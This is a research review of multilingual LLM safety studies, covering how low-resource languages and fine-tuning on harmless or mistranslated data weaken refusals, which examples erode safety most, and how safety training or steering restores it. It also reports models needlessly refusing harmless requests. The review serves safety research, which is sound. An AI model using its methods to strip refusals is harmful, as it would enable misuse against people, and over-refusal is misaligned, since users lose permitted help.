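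The studies conflict partly because they compare different languages. Portuguese and Hindi are at level 4, while the biggest rises in compliance in the other studies came at levels 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues' models complied about as rarely in Spanish, French and Italian as in English, so we shouldn't expect a steep rise in Portuguese. But that doesn't explain why compliance in Portuguese was so much lower.

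Scoring could explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, since Ivanova's rule counts nonsense as compliance, while the SORRY-Bench rule that Hawkins and colleagues used counts it as refusal. A model that produces more nonsense in a language it knows less well would therefore seem to refuse less under Ivanova's rule and more under SORRY-Bench's.

The models' English compliance rates also differ. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of Ivanova's English requests, so its rate had little room to fall, whereas Qwen3-0.6B already complied with most of the English requests in SORRY-Bench.

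The best evidence on model size comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page that would help carry it out. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. GPT-4o graded the final answers for harm, so nonsensical answers didn't count as compliance.

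For the four smallest models, the table below multiplies the share of requests for which a model opened the page by the share of the resulting answers that GPT-4o judged harmful. The results are rough because they leave out any harmful answers that a model gave without opening the page.

| Model | English | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili | Lao | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 23% | 11% | 30% | 22% |
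| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 57% | 54% | 56% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 60% | 70% | 71% | 61% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31% | 49% | 43% | 53% | 44% | 57% |

The two models with 3 billion parameters mostly gave harmful help about as often in other languages as in English, or less often. The two larger models gave it more often in every other language shown. The requests and scoring were the same for all four, so the difference must come from the models. Llama-3.2-3B is one of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned, and Qwen2.5-14B is the one Ivanova tested. Each behaved here much as it had in the earlier study.

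Model size probably matters because larger models understand more languages. A model gives harmful help only if it understands the request, doesn't refuse, and writes a usable answer. Llama-3.2-3B opened the page for 64% of the English requests and 98% of the Swahili ones, so it was less cautious in Swahili at that step. But only 11% of its Swahili answers were harmful, compared with 40% of its English ones.

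Nawal and colleagues found that, in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers became less common mainly on requests that the model hadn't understood. When these models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of their harmless answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer.

Bad translations of the requests are unlikely to explain these results. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check on meaning, the ten models still opened the page 23.3 percentage points more often than in English, compared with 27.5 points for the full set. The changes in harm for Igbo and Swahili also stayed in the same direction.

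If Gemma-3-1B started with a low compliance rate in Portuguese partly because it wrote poor Portuguese, then fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could raise the rate by improving its Portuguese, without weakening its refusals. Hawkins and colleagues raise this possibility. But improved language ability can't explain the rise in the model's compliance with English requests, which it could already understand and answer.

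### Commercial models and needless refusals

Nawal and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. On average, they opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 70.9% in the four lower-resource languages. The share of the resulting answers that were harmful rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. For harmless requests, the models opened about 95% of pages in both English and Igbo, so the increase in Igbo was limited to harmful requests.

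Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved only slightly differently in Igbo than in English. It opened the page for 39.5% of harmful requests in English and 48.0% in Igbo, and the share of harmful answers rose from 73.5% to 76.8%. Faruna reported a 40-point drop in refusals for the same model and language. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap between their results is another reason to suspect that framing and keyword scoring inflated Faruna's figure.

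Other commercial models also differ widely. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. It also found that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and gave little harmful help in any of them. A model can therefore become competent in a low-resource language without becoming more harmful in it.

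Measured refusal rates also depend on the choice of judge here. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares models' answers to unsafe requests in ten African languages with their answers to English translations of the same requests. Refusals were more common in English, and an existing judge found few in most of the African languages. A new judge built for the project found more refusals in the African languages, perhaps because it could read longer answers without cutting them off.

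The gap between languages looks different for harmless requests, which a safe model should also answer. *TukaBench* (2026) gives models harmless requests in English and six African languages, and the models often refused nearly half of them. The paper suggests that they react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. Needless refusals were not clearly more or less common in English than in the African languages, but irrelevant or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages.

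Aziz and colleagues found a far lower rate of needless refusals, averaging 9.8% in low-resource languages, but their harmless requests were ordinary instructions. This rate therefore depends heavily on how alarming the harmless requests sound, and comparisons between languages should use the same requests in each.

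## Does poor training text change a model's behaviour when the language is held fixed?

Comparing Irish with Spanish changes both the language and the quality of the text. Experiments within a single language, mostly English, avoid this problem. They show that the choice and wording of harmless examples can change how often a model gives harmful answers, sometimes by tens of percentage points. There is much less evidence that faulty text has this effect. Models trained on noisy web pages or scrambled instructions did about as well on ordinary tests as models trained on cleaner text. In one comparison, the harmless examples that weakened refusals most were ordinary English tasks with very short answers.

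### Cleaner web text did not produce better models

Two older studies tested the quality of pretraining text in languages with far less data than English. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues, 2022) compared Basque text from 33 websites picked for quality, mostly news sites, with the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, two collections filtered automatically from Common Crawl. Native speakers rated 100 documents from each collection without knowing their source. The researchers then pretrained a separate model on each collection and another on the Basque Wikipedia, and tested all four on five tasks, including sorting articles by topic and finding names.

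| Training text | Documents rated high-quality | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked websites | 66% | 423 million | 66.5 |
| CC100 | under 33% | 416 million | 67.9 |
| mC4 | under 33% | 1,004 million | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | not rated | 66 million | 58.9 |

The model trained on the cleanest collection did slightly worse than the models trained on the two noisy ones. Most of its gap to the CC100 model came from one task, judging the stance of tweets, which probably have less in common with news articles than with general web text. The model trained on Wikipedia, a small collection with a narrow range of topics, did worst by far. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the amount of text and its range of topics matter more than its quality, though they acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate quality from topic.

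van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They hired two professional linguists for each of 11 lower-resourced European languages to rate paragraphs from four web collections. In the seven languages that all four collections cover, an average of 84% of the paragraphs in MaCoCu and OSCAR were usable running text, compared with 79% in CC100 and 64% in mC4. The Maltese part of mC4 was the worst: 164 of the 200 sampled paragraphs were in the wrong language or weren't language at all.

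They then trained an existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, further on each collection and tested it in five of the languages. CC100 came first, with an average rank of 1.25 over four tasks, and OSCAR came last of the four collections, with 3.05. OSCAR was also usually the smallest collection, so the researchers compared the models again after a fifth of the training, when size should matter less. CC100 still led, and the other three were about level. However, XLM-RoBERTa's developers had originally trained it on CC100, which may have given that collection an advantage. The researchers didn't train a model on the Maltese text, so they didn't test the effect of the worst data they had found.

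Neither study could measure refusals, because the models were encoders, which label text or pick out parts of it rather than write answers. Both teams note that quality may matter more for models that generate text. Both also varied the pretraining text, whereas the known errors in Hawkins and colleagues' Irish data are in the fine-tuning examples. Random errors may largely average out over hundreds of millions of tokens, but they are less likely to do so over 1,000 examples.

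### Scrambled instructions with good answers

Later experiments use models that write answers, and some damage the text on purpose so that little else changes. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, started with 122,806 English examples from three instruction sets, including Dolly. They damaged the instructions in six ways:

- removing small function words such as "the" and "of"
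- shuffling 25% of the words
- deleting 25% of the words
- replacing 25% of the words with a language model's guesses
- inserting extra words that a language model had guessed
- misspelling 25% of the words, so that "given paragraph" became "givdn paragraphu"

The researchers made versions of the data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the instructions were damaged, divided equally among the six kinds of damage. They fine-tuned four base models on each version, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from the Llama-3.1 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They trained for one pass over the data, using LoRA or, for the larger models, a more compressed form of it.

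Damaging every instruction hardly affected ordinary test scores. The MMLU score changed by at most half a point in any of the four models, and the score on school maths problems by at most 0.6 points. But MMLU is a poor test of the damage, because fine-tuning on intact data hardly improved the score. The smaller Qwen model scored 74.3% before fine-tuning, and the same after training on either intact or damaged instructions.

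In two smaller experiments, Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one instruction set at a time and also ran two safety-related tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and is scored by the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. ToxiGen prompts a model to write hateful text about different groups, and a classifier counts the toxic results.

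| Fine-tuning data | School maths | Truthful and informative | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 33.5% | 85.4% |
| Dolly, intact | 50.0% | 32.8% | 87.4% |
| Dolly, function words removed | 50.5% | 35.0% | 85.2% |
| Dolly, 25% of words shuffled | 50.5% | 36.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT4-Alpaca, intact | 56.0% | 60.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca, all words shuffled | 58.0% | 61.3% | 90.2% |

The damaged versions did slightly better than the intact ones throughout, but the maths scores varied by about two points between runs, so those gains may be chance. Switching from Dolly to GPT4-Alpaca, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, affected truthfulness much more than any damage to the instructions did. In the main experiment, the two smaller models produced less toxic text after training on fully damaged instructions, while the largest Qwen model did better with intact ones.

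These safety results provide little evidence about refusals because the researchers started with base models, which had received no safety training. Toxic output was also already at 85% before fine-tuning, which left little room for it to rise.

The experiment also left the responses intact. If a scrambled request to shorten a paragraph comes with the paragraph and a good shorter version, the model can still infer the task. The results may therefore apply to Irish examples with mistranslated instructions, but not to those with mistranslated responses.

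A few answers suggest that errors of meaning may be more serious than surface errors. The largest Llama model, trained only on damaged instructions, still picked the phrase with its adjectives in the correct order when the question was misspelled or lacked function words. It chose wrongly when "following" replaced "correct" and when two key words were missing. These are too few questions to establish a rule, but the contrast resembles the one between Tagalog, where most translation errors were small, and Irish, where 17% of the audited examples had the wrong meaning.

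### Rewording good answers changed refusals

Experiments that alter the training answers give different results. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three safety-trained chat models on harmless medical, programming and science data. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite every answer as a clearly structured text with itemised points, without changing its meaning, and repeated the fine-tuning on the rewritten data. They tested each model on 5,000 plain harmful questions. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

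| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Medical, original | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medical, rewritten | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Programming, original | 4.3% | 29.8% | 3.2% |
| Programming, rewritten | 2.7% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Science, original | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Science, rewritten | 1.5% | 12.2% | 5.3% |

Rewriting the training answers lowered the share of unsafe responses in eight of the nine comparisons. It lowered the share in all nine on another 5,000 questions, which were disguised or altered to get past a model's refusals. On the plain questions, the largest drop was in Mistral after training on science data, from 46.7% to 12.2%. Each pair had the same subject matter and language, so the wording of harmless answers can evidently have a large effect on how often a model responds unsafely.

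Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the layout of the answers. Their experiment can't separate layout from authorship, because a safety-trained chat model wrote all the new answers. That model may have added a cautious tone, or used phrasing that the other chat models already tended to use, so fine-tuning had less to change.

They also found that some answers in another dataset, about Singaporean culture, contained phrases such as "as an AI". When they reformatted this dataset in the style of the original medical answers, Llama-3's unsafe share was 3.1% with these phrases and 39.3% without them. The effect was smaller in Mistral (24.0% against 38.0%) and slight in Qwen2 (4.3% against 5.8%). An error-free translation could therefore affect refusals if it changed features like these. Counting mistranslations, as Hawkins and colleagues did, would not detect this.

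### Which harmless examples weaken refusals most?

Instead of altering examples, researchers can sort them and fine-tune models on different groups. One way to sort them uses the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly make an example's answer more probable. For a request *x* with target answer *y*, the gradient norm is

G = ‖∇L(x, y; θ₀)‖

where L is the loss (the quantity that training reduces), θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. G tends to be large when the model gives the target answer a low probability, since the weights then have more to change.

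Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed G for the 15,000 examples in Dolly. For each of two chat models, they fine-tuned one copy on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, another on the 3,000 closest to the median, and a third on 3,000 chosen at random. They tested each copy on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier to identify harmful answers.

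| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Large gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The groups of examples were the same size and came from the same English dataset, but fine-tuning on large-gradient examples led to about three times as many harmful answers as fine-tuning on moderate-gradient ones. In a longer experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on four datasets in turn. Small-gradient examples weakened refusals the least, though the models learned their tasks slightly less well.

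To find out what the large-gradient examples were, Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 of the Dolly examples using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Group | Average gradient norm | Average loss per token | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | 1.35 | 1.67 | 202 tokens |
| Moderate gradients | 3.89 | 2.33 | 55 tokens |
| Large gradients | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 tokens |

The loss of 5.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 190, compared with 10 for the moderate group. The large-gradient answers were hard to predict mainly because they were short. Many came from tasks such as sorting items into categories or answering a question from a given passage. A chat model would normally answer in a full sentence or more, so it gives a low probability to a one-name answer. The researchers describe these examples as mismatches of format rather than content.

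Length also affects the gradient directly. The loss for an example is usually an average over the tokens of its answer. If the tokens' gradients were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the average over n tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. An answer of 11.5 tokens would then have a gradient about four times as large as one of 202 tokens, even if its words were no harder to predict. The actual gradient was about twelve times as large, so length alone could explain a good part of the difference.

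Very short answers may weaken refusals by training a model to skip its usual opening. Many refusals begin with a stock phrase, and a model that has learned to start with the answer may no longer produce one. Bach and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that large-gradient examples move a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Consistent with this, models trained on those examples had output probabilities closer to the pretrained model's, and further from the chat model's, than models trained on moderate examples did.

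However, short answers alone can't explain why refusals weaken. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on film-review labels, which were presumably about a word each, weakened refusals far less than training on school maths problems did. A model may learn a single labelling task quickly and change little after that, whereas Dolly's short answers cover many different tasks.

### The direction of a gradient may matter more than its size

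The obvious reading of these results is that large gradients cause large changes to the weights, which destroy refusals. This is doubtful because of the way the models were trained. Bach and colleagues used AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Leaving out some details, each weight changes in proportion to

m / √v

where m is a running average of its gradient and v is a running average of the gradient's square. If every gradient in a dataset became four times as large, m and √v would both grow fourfold and the step would stay the same. Since each model in the comparison saw only one group of examples, much of the difference in size between the groups should have cancelled out. What remains is the direction of the changes.

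Bach and colleagues also found that limiting the size of the gradients during training reduced the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, averaged over the four stages of the longer experiment. Training on moderate-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2%. They conclude that the kind of example matters, not just the size of its gradient. They checked whether large gradients point back towards the pretrained weights, and found a weak tendency to do so in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers.

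Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied refusal directions across languages, tested direction more fully. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and called the resulting change in its weights the danger direction. They got a safety direction in a similar way, by training the model to prefer safe answers. Each harmless example then received the score

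risk = Σ [cos(update, danger) − cos(update, safety)]

where the update is the change in weights that one training step on the example would cause, and the sum runs over the weight matrices to which LoRA adds its small ones. Because it uses cosine similarity, the score depends only on direction.

To check the scores, they drew five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. If a score works well, the rate of harmful answers should fall steadily from the first set to the last. They compared their score with several others, including one from other researchers that combines gradient size with answer length. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were harmful after training on Dolly examples.

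| Score used to sort the examples | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size and answer length | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Direction, ignoring size | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Direction, with size left in | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |

Only the score that ignores gradient size put the five sets in the right order. When Wang and colleagues included gradient size, examples with short answers rose to the top of the ranking, although they did not always do more damage. The score based on gradient size and answer length also did not produce a steady decline in the other five combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-8B and Alpaca, the examples with the safest scores did the most harm.

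This result does not directly contradict the earlier experiment. The two studies used different models and test questions, and the score that failed adds answer length to gradient size, so it ranks long answers higher than gradient size alone would. Together, though, the studies suggest that gradient size can roughly identify risky examples in some datasets but does not reliably measure how much an example weakens refusals.

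The direction score also has a weakness, because the researchers had to choose a partly trained version of the model as a starting point for calculating it. They usually took the version most sensitive to the danger direction, but sometimes replaced it when its scores didn't predict the damage consistently. The steady declines, which appeared in 10 of 12 cases, are therefore weaker evidence than if the choice had been fixed in advance. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the five sets correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which is more convincing.

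Fine-tuning the same model on two different sets of 1,000 harmless English examples, drawn from the same dataset, produced harmful-answer rates of 71.3% and 2.6%. Hawkins and colleagues used the same 1,000 examples in every language, so differences between languages in their results can't come from choosing different examples. But translation can still alter the length, wording and layout of each answer, which might change how training on it affects the model.

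### Would faulty Irish produce large gradients?

In Gemma-3-1B, Irish weakened refusals less than the other languages did, which counts against one explanation these findings suggest for how bad translations could affect refusals. Under that explanation, faulty text in a rare language would be hard to predict, so it would produce large gradients, which are associated with weaker refusals. Irish should then have weakened refusals more than the other languages.

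The argument could fail at its first step, because a translation error need not make the answer hard to predict. Suppose a question about the capital of France is mistranslated into Irish as a question about France's longest river, while the answer still describes Paris. The first few words of the answer may have a high loss, but after that each sentence about Paris follows naturally from the one before. Most of the answer's tokens would have an ordinary loss, so the error would have less effect on the average.

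Correct Irish could be very hard to predict for a model that has seen little of it, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the text is faulty. But if a tokenizer splits Irish words into many pieces, some of the later pieces are easy to guess from the earlier ones. That could make the average gradient smaller, so we can't be sure that Irish examples have larger gradients than Spanish ones.

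It is also uncertain whether large gradients from Irish text would weaken refusals. The large-gradient examples that Bach and colleagues found were short English answers, which push a chat model away from its usual way of replying. A large gradient from Irish text might mostly push the model to spell Irish words and put them in order. Salim and colleagues' work on Javanese suggests that changes of this kind happen largely in a model's late layers. If changes there have little effect on refusal, large Irish gradients could leave refusals mostly intact.

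Having to learn Irish might explain Gemma-3-1B's result, but this is a guess. Gemma-3-1B presumably had to learn some Tagalog and Greek too, yet its compliance rose steeply in both. Both Llama models also complied with more harmful English requests after Irish fine-tuning. The explanation therefore works only if Gemma-3-1B had far more to learn about Irish than about Tagalog, and more to learn about Irish than the Llama models did.

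None of the gradient experiments described here used mistranslated text or any language other than English. They also didn't train models on wrong answers, which would be the nearest English equivalent of the errors of meaning in the Irish data. Calculating gradients for Hawkins and colleagues' nine sets of examples would take little compute because it requires no fine-tuning. Comparing the gradients of Irish examples that the Irish reviewer marked as inaccurate with those of the accurate ones would show whether translation errors change the gradient's size or direction.

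## Does safety training in the language itself restore refusals?

Safety training in a language can help show why a model answers harmful requests in that language. For example, good Hausa examples should solve the problem if the model was trained on too few refusals in Hausa, but they may do little if it can barely process Hausa. So far, safety training has worked well in languages that models were already fairly good at, such as Slovenian, and poorly in languages such as Igbo and Kamba. But the Igbo and Kamba training text was uncorrected machine translation, so the poor results don't show which cause matters more.

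### Weak gains from translated safety data

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a base model with no safety training, on examples from HH-RLHF. This dataset contains English conversations in which people marked the better of two answers. The researchers used a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model to translate the examples into nine other languages. Five of the ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Mongolian and Kamba, which is spoken in Kenya).

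GPT-4 sorted the answers to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and the researchers calculated

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful + harmless answers)

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Example answers, all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Example answers, English only | 65.6% | 81.6% |
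| Example answers, Kamba only | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Training on example answers in all ten languages lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 points in low-resource ones. (The paper gives 23.0 for the first figure, apparently because the researchers subtracted from the wrong starting rate.) Training only on English halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but training only on Kamba barely changed the rate in Kamba, which went from 74% to 75%.

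Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between high- and low-resource languages to pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups, and a wide gap appeared only after safety training, even though each language had the same examples. They reason that the model had read too little text in languages such as Igbo or Kamba to learn from those examples. To test this, they repeated the safety training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups than without the extra pretraining. If a shortage of low-resource text were the main obstacle, one would expect the low-resource group to improve more.

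Poor translation could also explain the weak gains. The same small translation model produced the training text and the test requests, and translated the answers back for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise but didn't measure it. Their reward model, which learns to pick the better of two answers, was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. The low score could mean that the model can't read a language such as Igbo, or that translation blurred the difference between the two answers.

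The harmful rate is also calculated from few answers, because it excludes irrelevant ones. Before training, only 18% of the model's answers in Igbo were relevant. Training can change both which answers are counted and how harmful they are.

### Correcting Hausa examples by hand

Examples corrected by native speakers would help to separate the two explanations. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) built such a set for Hausa in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They translated 10,000 English safety examples with Google Translate, and people then corrected 3,000 of the translations for grammar, meaning, formality and local setting. The meaning needed checking partly because machine translation had softened harmful language. Similar softening could have misled Shen and colleagues' reward model.

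Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, first on the corrected examples alone and then on all 10,000. They also trained each version further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 ordinary requests in Hausa.

| Training | Harmful requests: judged safe | Ordinary requests: refused | Fluency score when answering harmful requests |
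|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 corrected | 100% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| 3,000 corrected and 7,000 uncorrected | 100% | 24.5% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 corrected, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| All 10,000, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 3.6% |

The untrained model's perfect score is misleading because Gemini marked answers safe if they gave no help, even when the model didn't refuse. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the model rambled about the shop. Every version scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether training on Hausa examples restores refusals.

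Uncorrected text can be useful. Adding 7,000 raw translations made refusals more fluent and cut needless refusals from 40.5% to 24.5%, a drop too large to be chance with 200 requests. But the addition also more than tripled the number of training examples, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of quality. Training on 3,000 uncorrected examples would have measured it.

Lemofouet and colleagues credit DPO with teaching the model when to refuse. But the DPO versions' scores and some of their answers are nearly identical to the untrained model's, so DPO may just have undone the earlier training. The helpfulness scores are also doubtful. When asked about *dahu*, a millet dish, one version described an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful.

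### Better results in familiar languages

Safety training worked far better in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) put real posts from Singaporean forums into templates that imitate requests to a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic ones. The researchers then fine-tuned SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 examples, half toxic and half harmless.

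Some versions had a second training stage with either DPO or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, which Lim and colleagues had only for toxic requests. KTO only needs each answer to be labeled good or bad, so it could also use answers to harmless requests.

| Training | Toxic requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Toxic answers to toxic requests |
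|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| Example answers | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Example answers, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Example answers, then KTO on toxic requests only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |
| Example answers, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| DPO alone | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |

Refusals rose from 9.3% to 98.5%, and responses to harmless requests hardly worsened. The paper's headline figure of a 99% reduction in toxicity is too high, because toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The two scoring tools also disagree, since refusals and toxic answers in the second row add up to more than 100%, which means at least 7% of answers counted as both.

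This fits the idea that good examples are enough when a model already understands the language. But Lim and colleagues also had authentic text and a newer model, so their success may not be due to the easier language.

European languages are a harder test because a model can't rely on its English to handle a language like Latvian. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used one model to write harmful requests directly in each of 12 languages, without translation, and another to write the refusals. An audit of 1,200 examples found that every refusal was valid. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal direction had already been deleted to remove its refusals, and trained it with DPO on 2,889 pairs in a single language.

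| Tested in | Original chat model | Refusals removed | Trained on English | Trained on the tested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 41.9% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 53.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% |

The figures are compliance rates. Training in Latvian restored refusals in Latvian, but training in English worked slightly better. The model therefore didn't need examples of refusals in Latvian, and evidently knew enough of the language to apply what it had learned in English. English training had no such effect on Igbo or Kamba in Shen and colleagues' older model, which fits their view that a model must know a language before safety training can work in it.

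Krasnodębska and colleagues may have had an easier task because their model had once been safety-trained, and restoring a behaviour could take less training than teaching a new one. But the trained models refused more than the original had, so the training did more than restore lost refusals. The test requests were also produced by the same process as the training requests, which probably makes the results look better than they would on other requests.

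English-only training reduced the share of answers in the user's language by nearly 40% for Slovenian, Slovak, Czech and German. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed, but fluency and correctness fell more in the low-resource languages than in the others. The researchers didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests.

In a smaller experiment, safety training in several languages generally worked better than training in English. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), fine-tuned a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 1,000 safety examples. On one benchmark, the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi was 37.4% before training, 66.0% after training in English and 82.6% after training on translated requests, reasoning and answers. The results for Hindi didn't always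 follow this pattern. All five languages have more data available than Igbo.

### Safety examples that made models less safe

The content of a refusal can matter more than its language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, from English to Bengali and Hindi. They then used LoRA to train three smaller, weaker models on its answers. GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses to 3,150 other prompts, including some in Swahili and Javanese, two languages that weren't in the training data.

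| Model | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only | School maths before | School maths after training on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

All three models gave more unsafe answers, though Llama's increase could be due to chance. Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose sharply in both high-resource languages (2.9% to 16.9%) and low-resource ones (7.2% to 25.3%), so poor ability in low-resource languages can't be the main reason.

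Zhang and colleagues partly blame the style of o1-mini's answers. A judge model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a dangerous subject carefully without giving harmful help. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became less safe, but by a smaller margin. Dropping the other answers also shrank the training set by about two-fifths, which could itself explain the improvement, since the researchers didn't test a random selection of the same size. The loss in maths, their only measure of ordinary ability, remained.

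Qwen's results in Swahili show that a model can give more unsafe answers as it gets better at a language. Before training, 87% of its answers were invalid, meaning nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, that share fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much.

Poor translations may weaken refusals even when they appear only in the harmless part of the training data. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-chat to resist harmful requests in six languages, including Swahili and Amharic. They alternated this with ordinary chat examples to preserve the model's abilities. One version used English chat examples and the other used machine translations, which were often nonsensical in the less-resourced languages. The version with English chat examples complied with harmful requests less often in eight of the nine test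 languages. In Vietnamese, for example, its compliance rate was 0.4%, against 1.9% for the other version.

Dunca and colleagues suspect that the bad translations are the cause. Their comparison can't confirm this because it changes both the language and the quality of the chat examples. It also provides little evidence about Swahili and Amharic, where the original model complied with at most 0.5% of requests and the judge was unreliable.

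### Adjusting internal states without training

A repair that uses no text in the target language tests whether the ability to refuse is already there. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Faruna computed a refusal direction from English requests and pushed the model's internal state along it while the model was answering:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

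Here h is the internal state at one layer, v̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α is the minimum position along that direction. If h's position along v̂ is below α, the formula raises it to α. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged, and in both cases the model's weights stay the same.

The test set had about 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests in each language. For Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, adding the published gains to the starting rates gives these refusal rates:

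| Language | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
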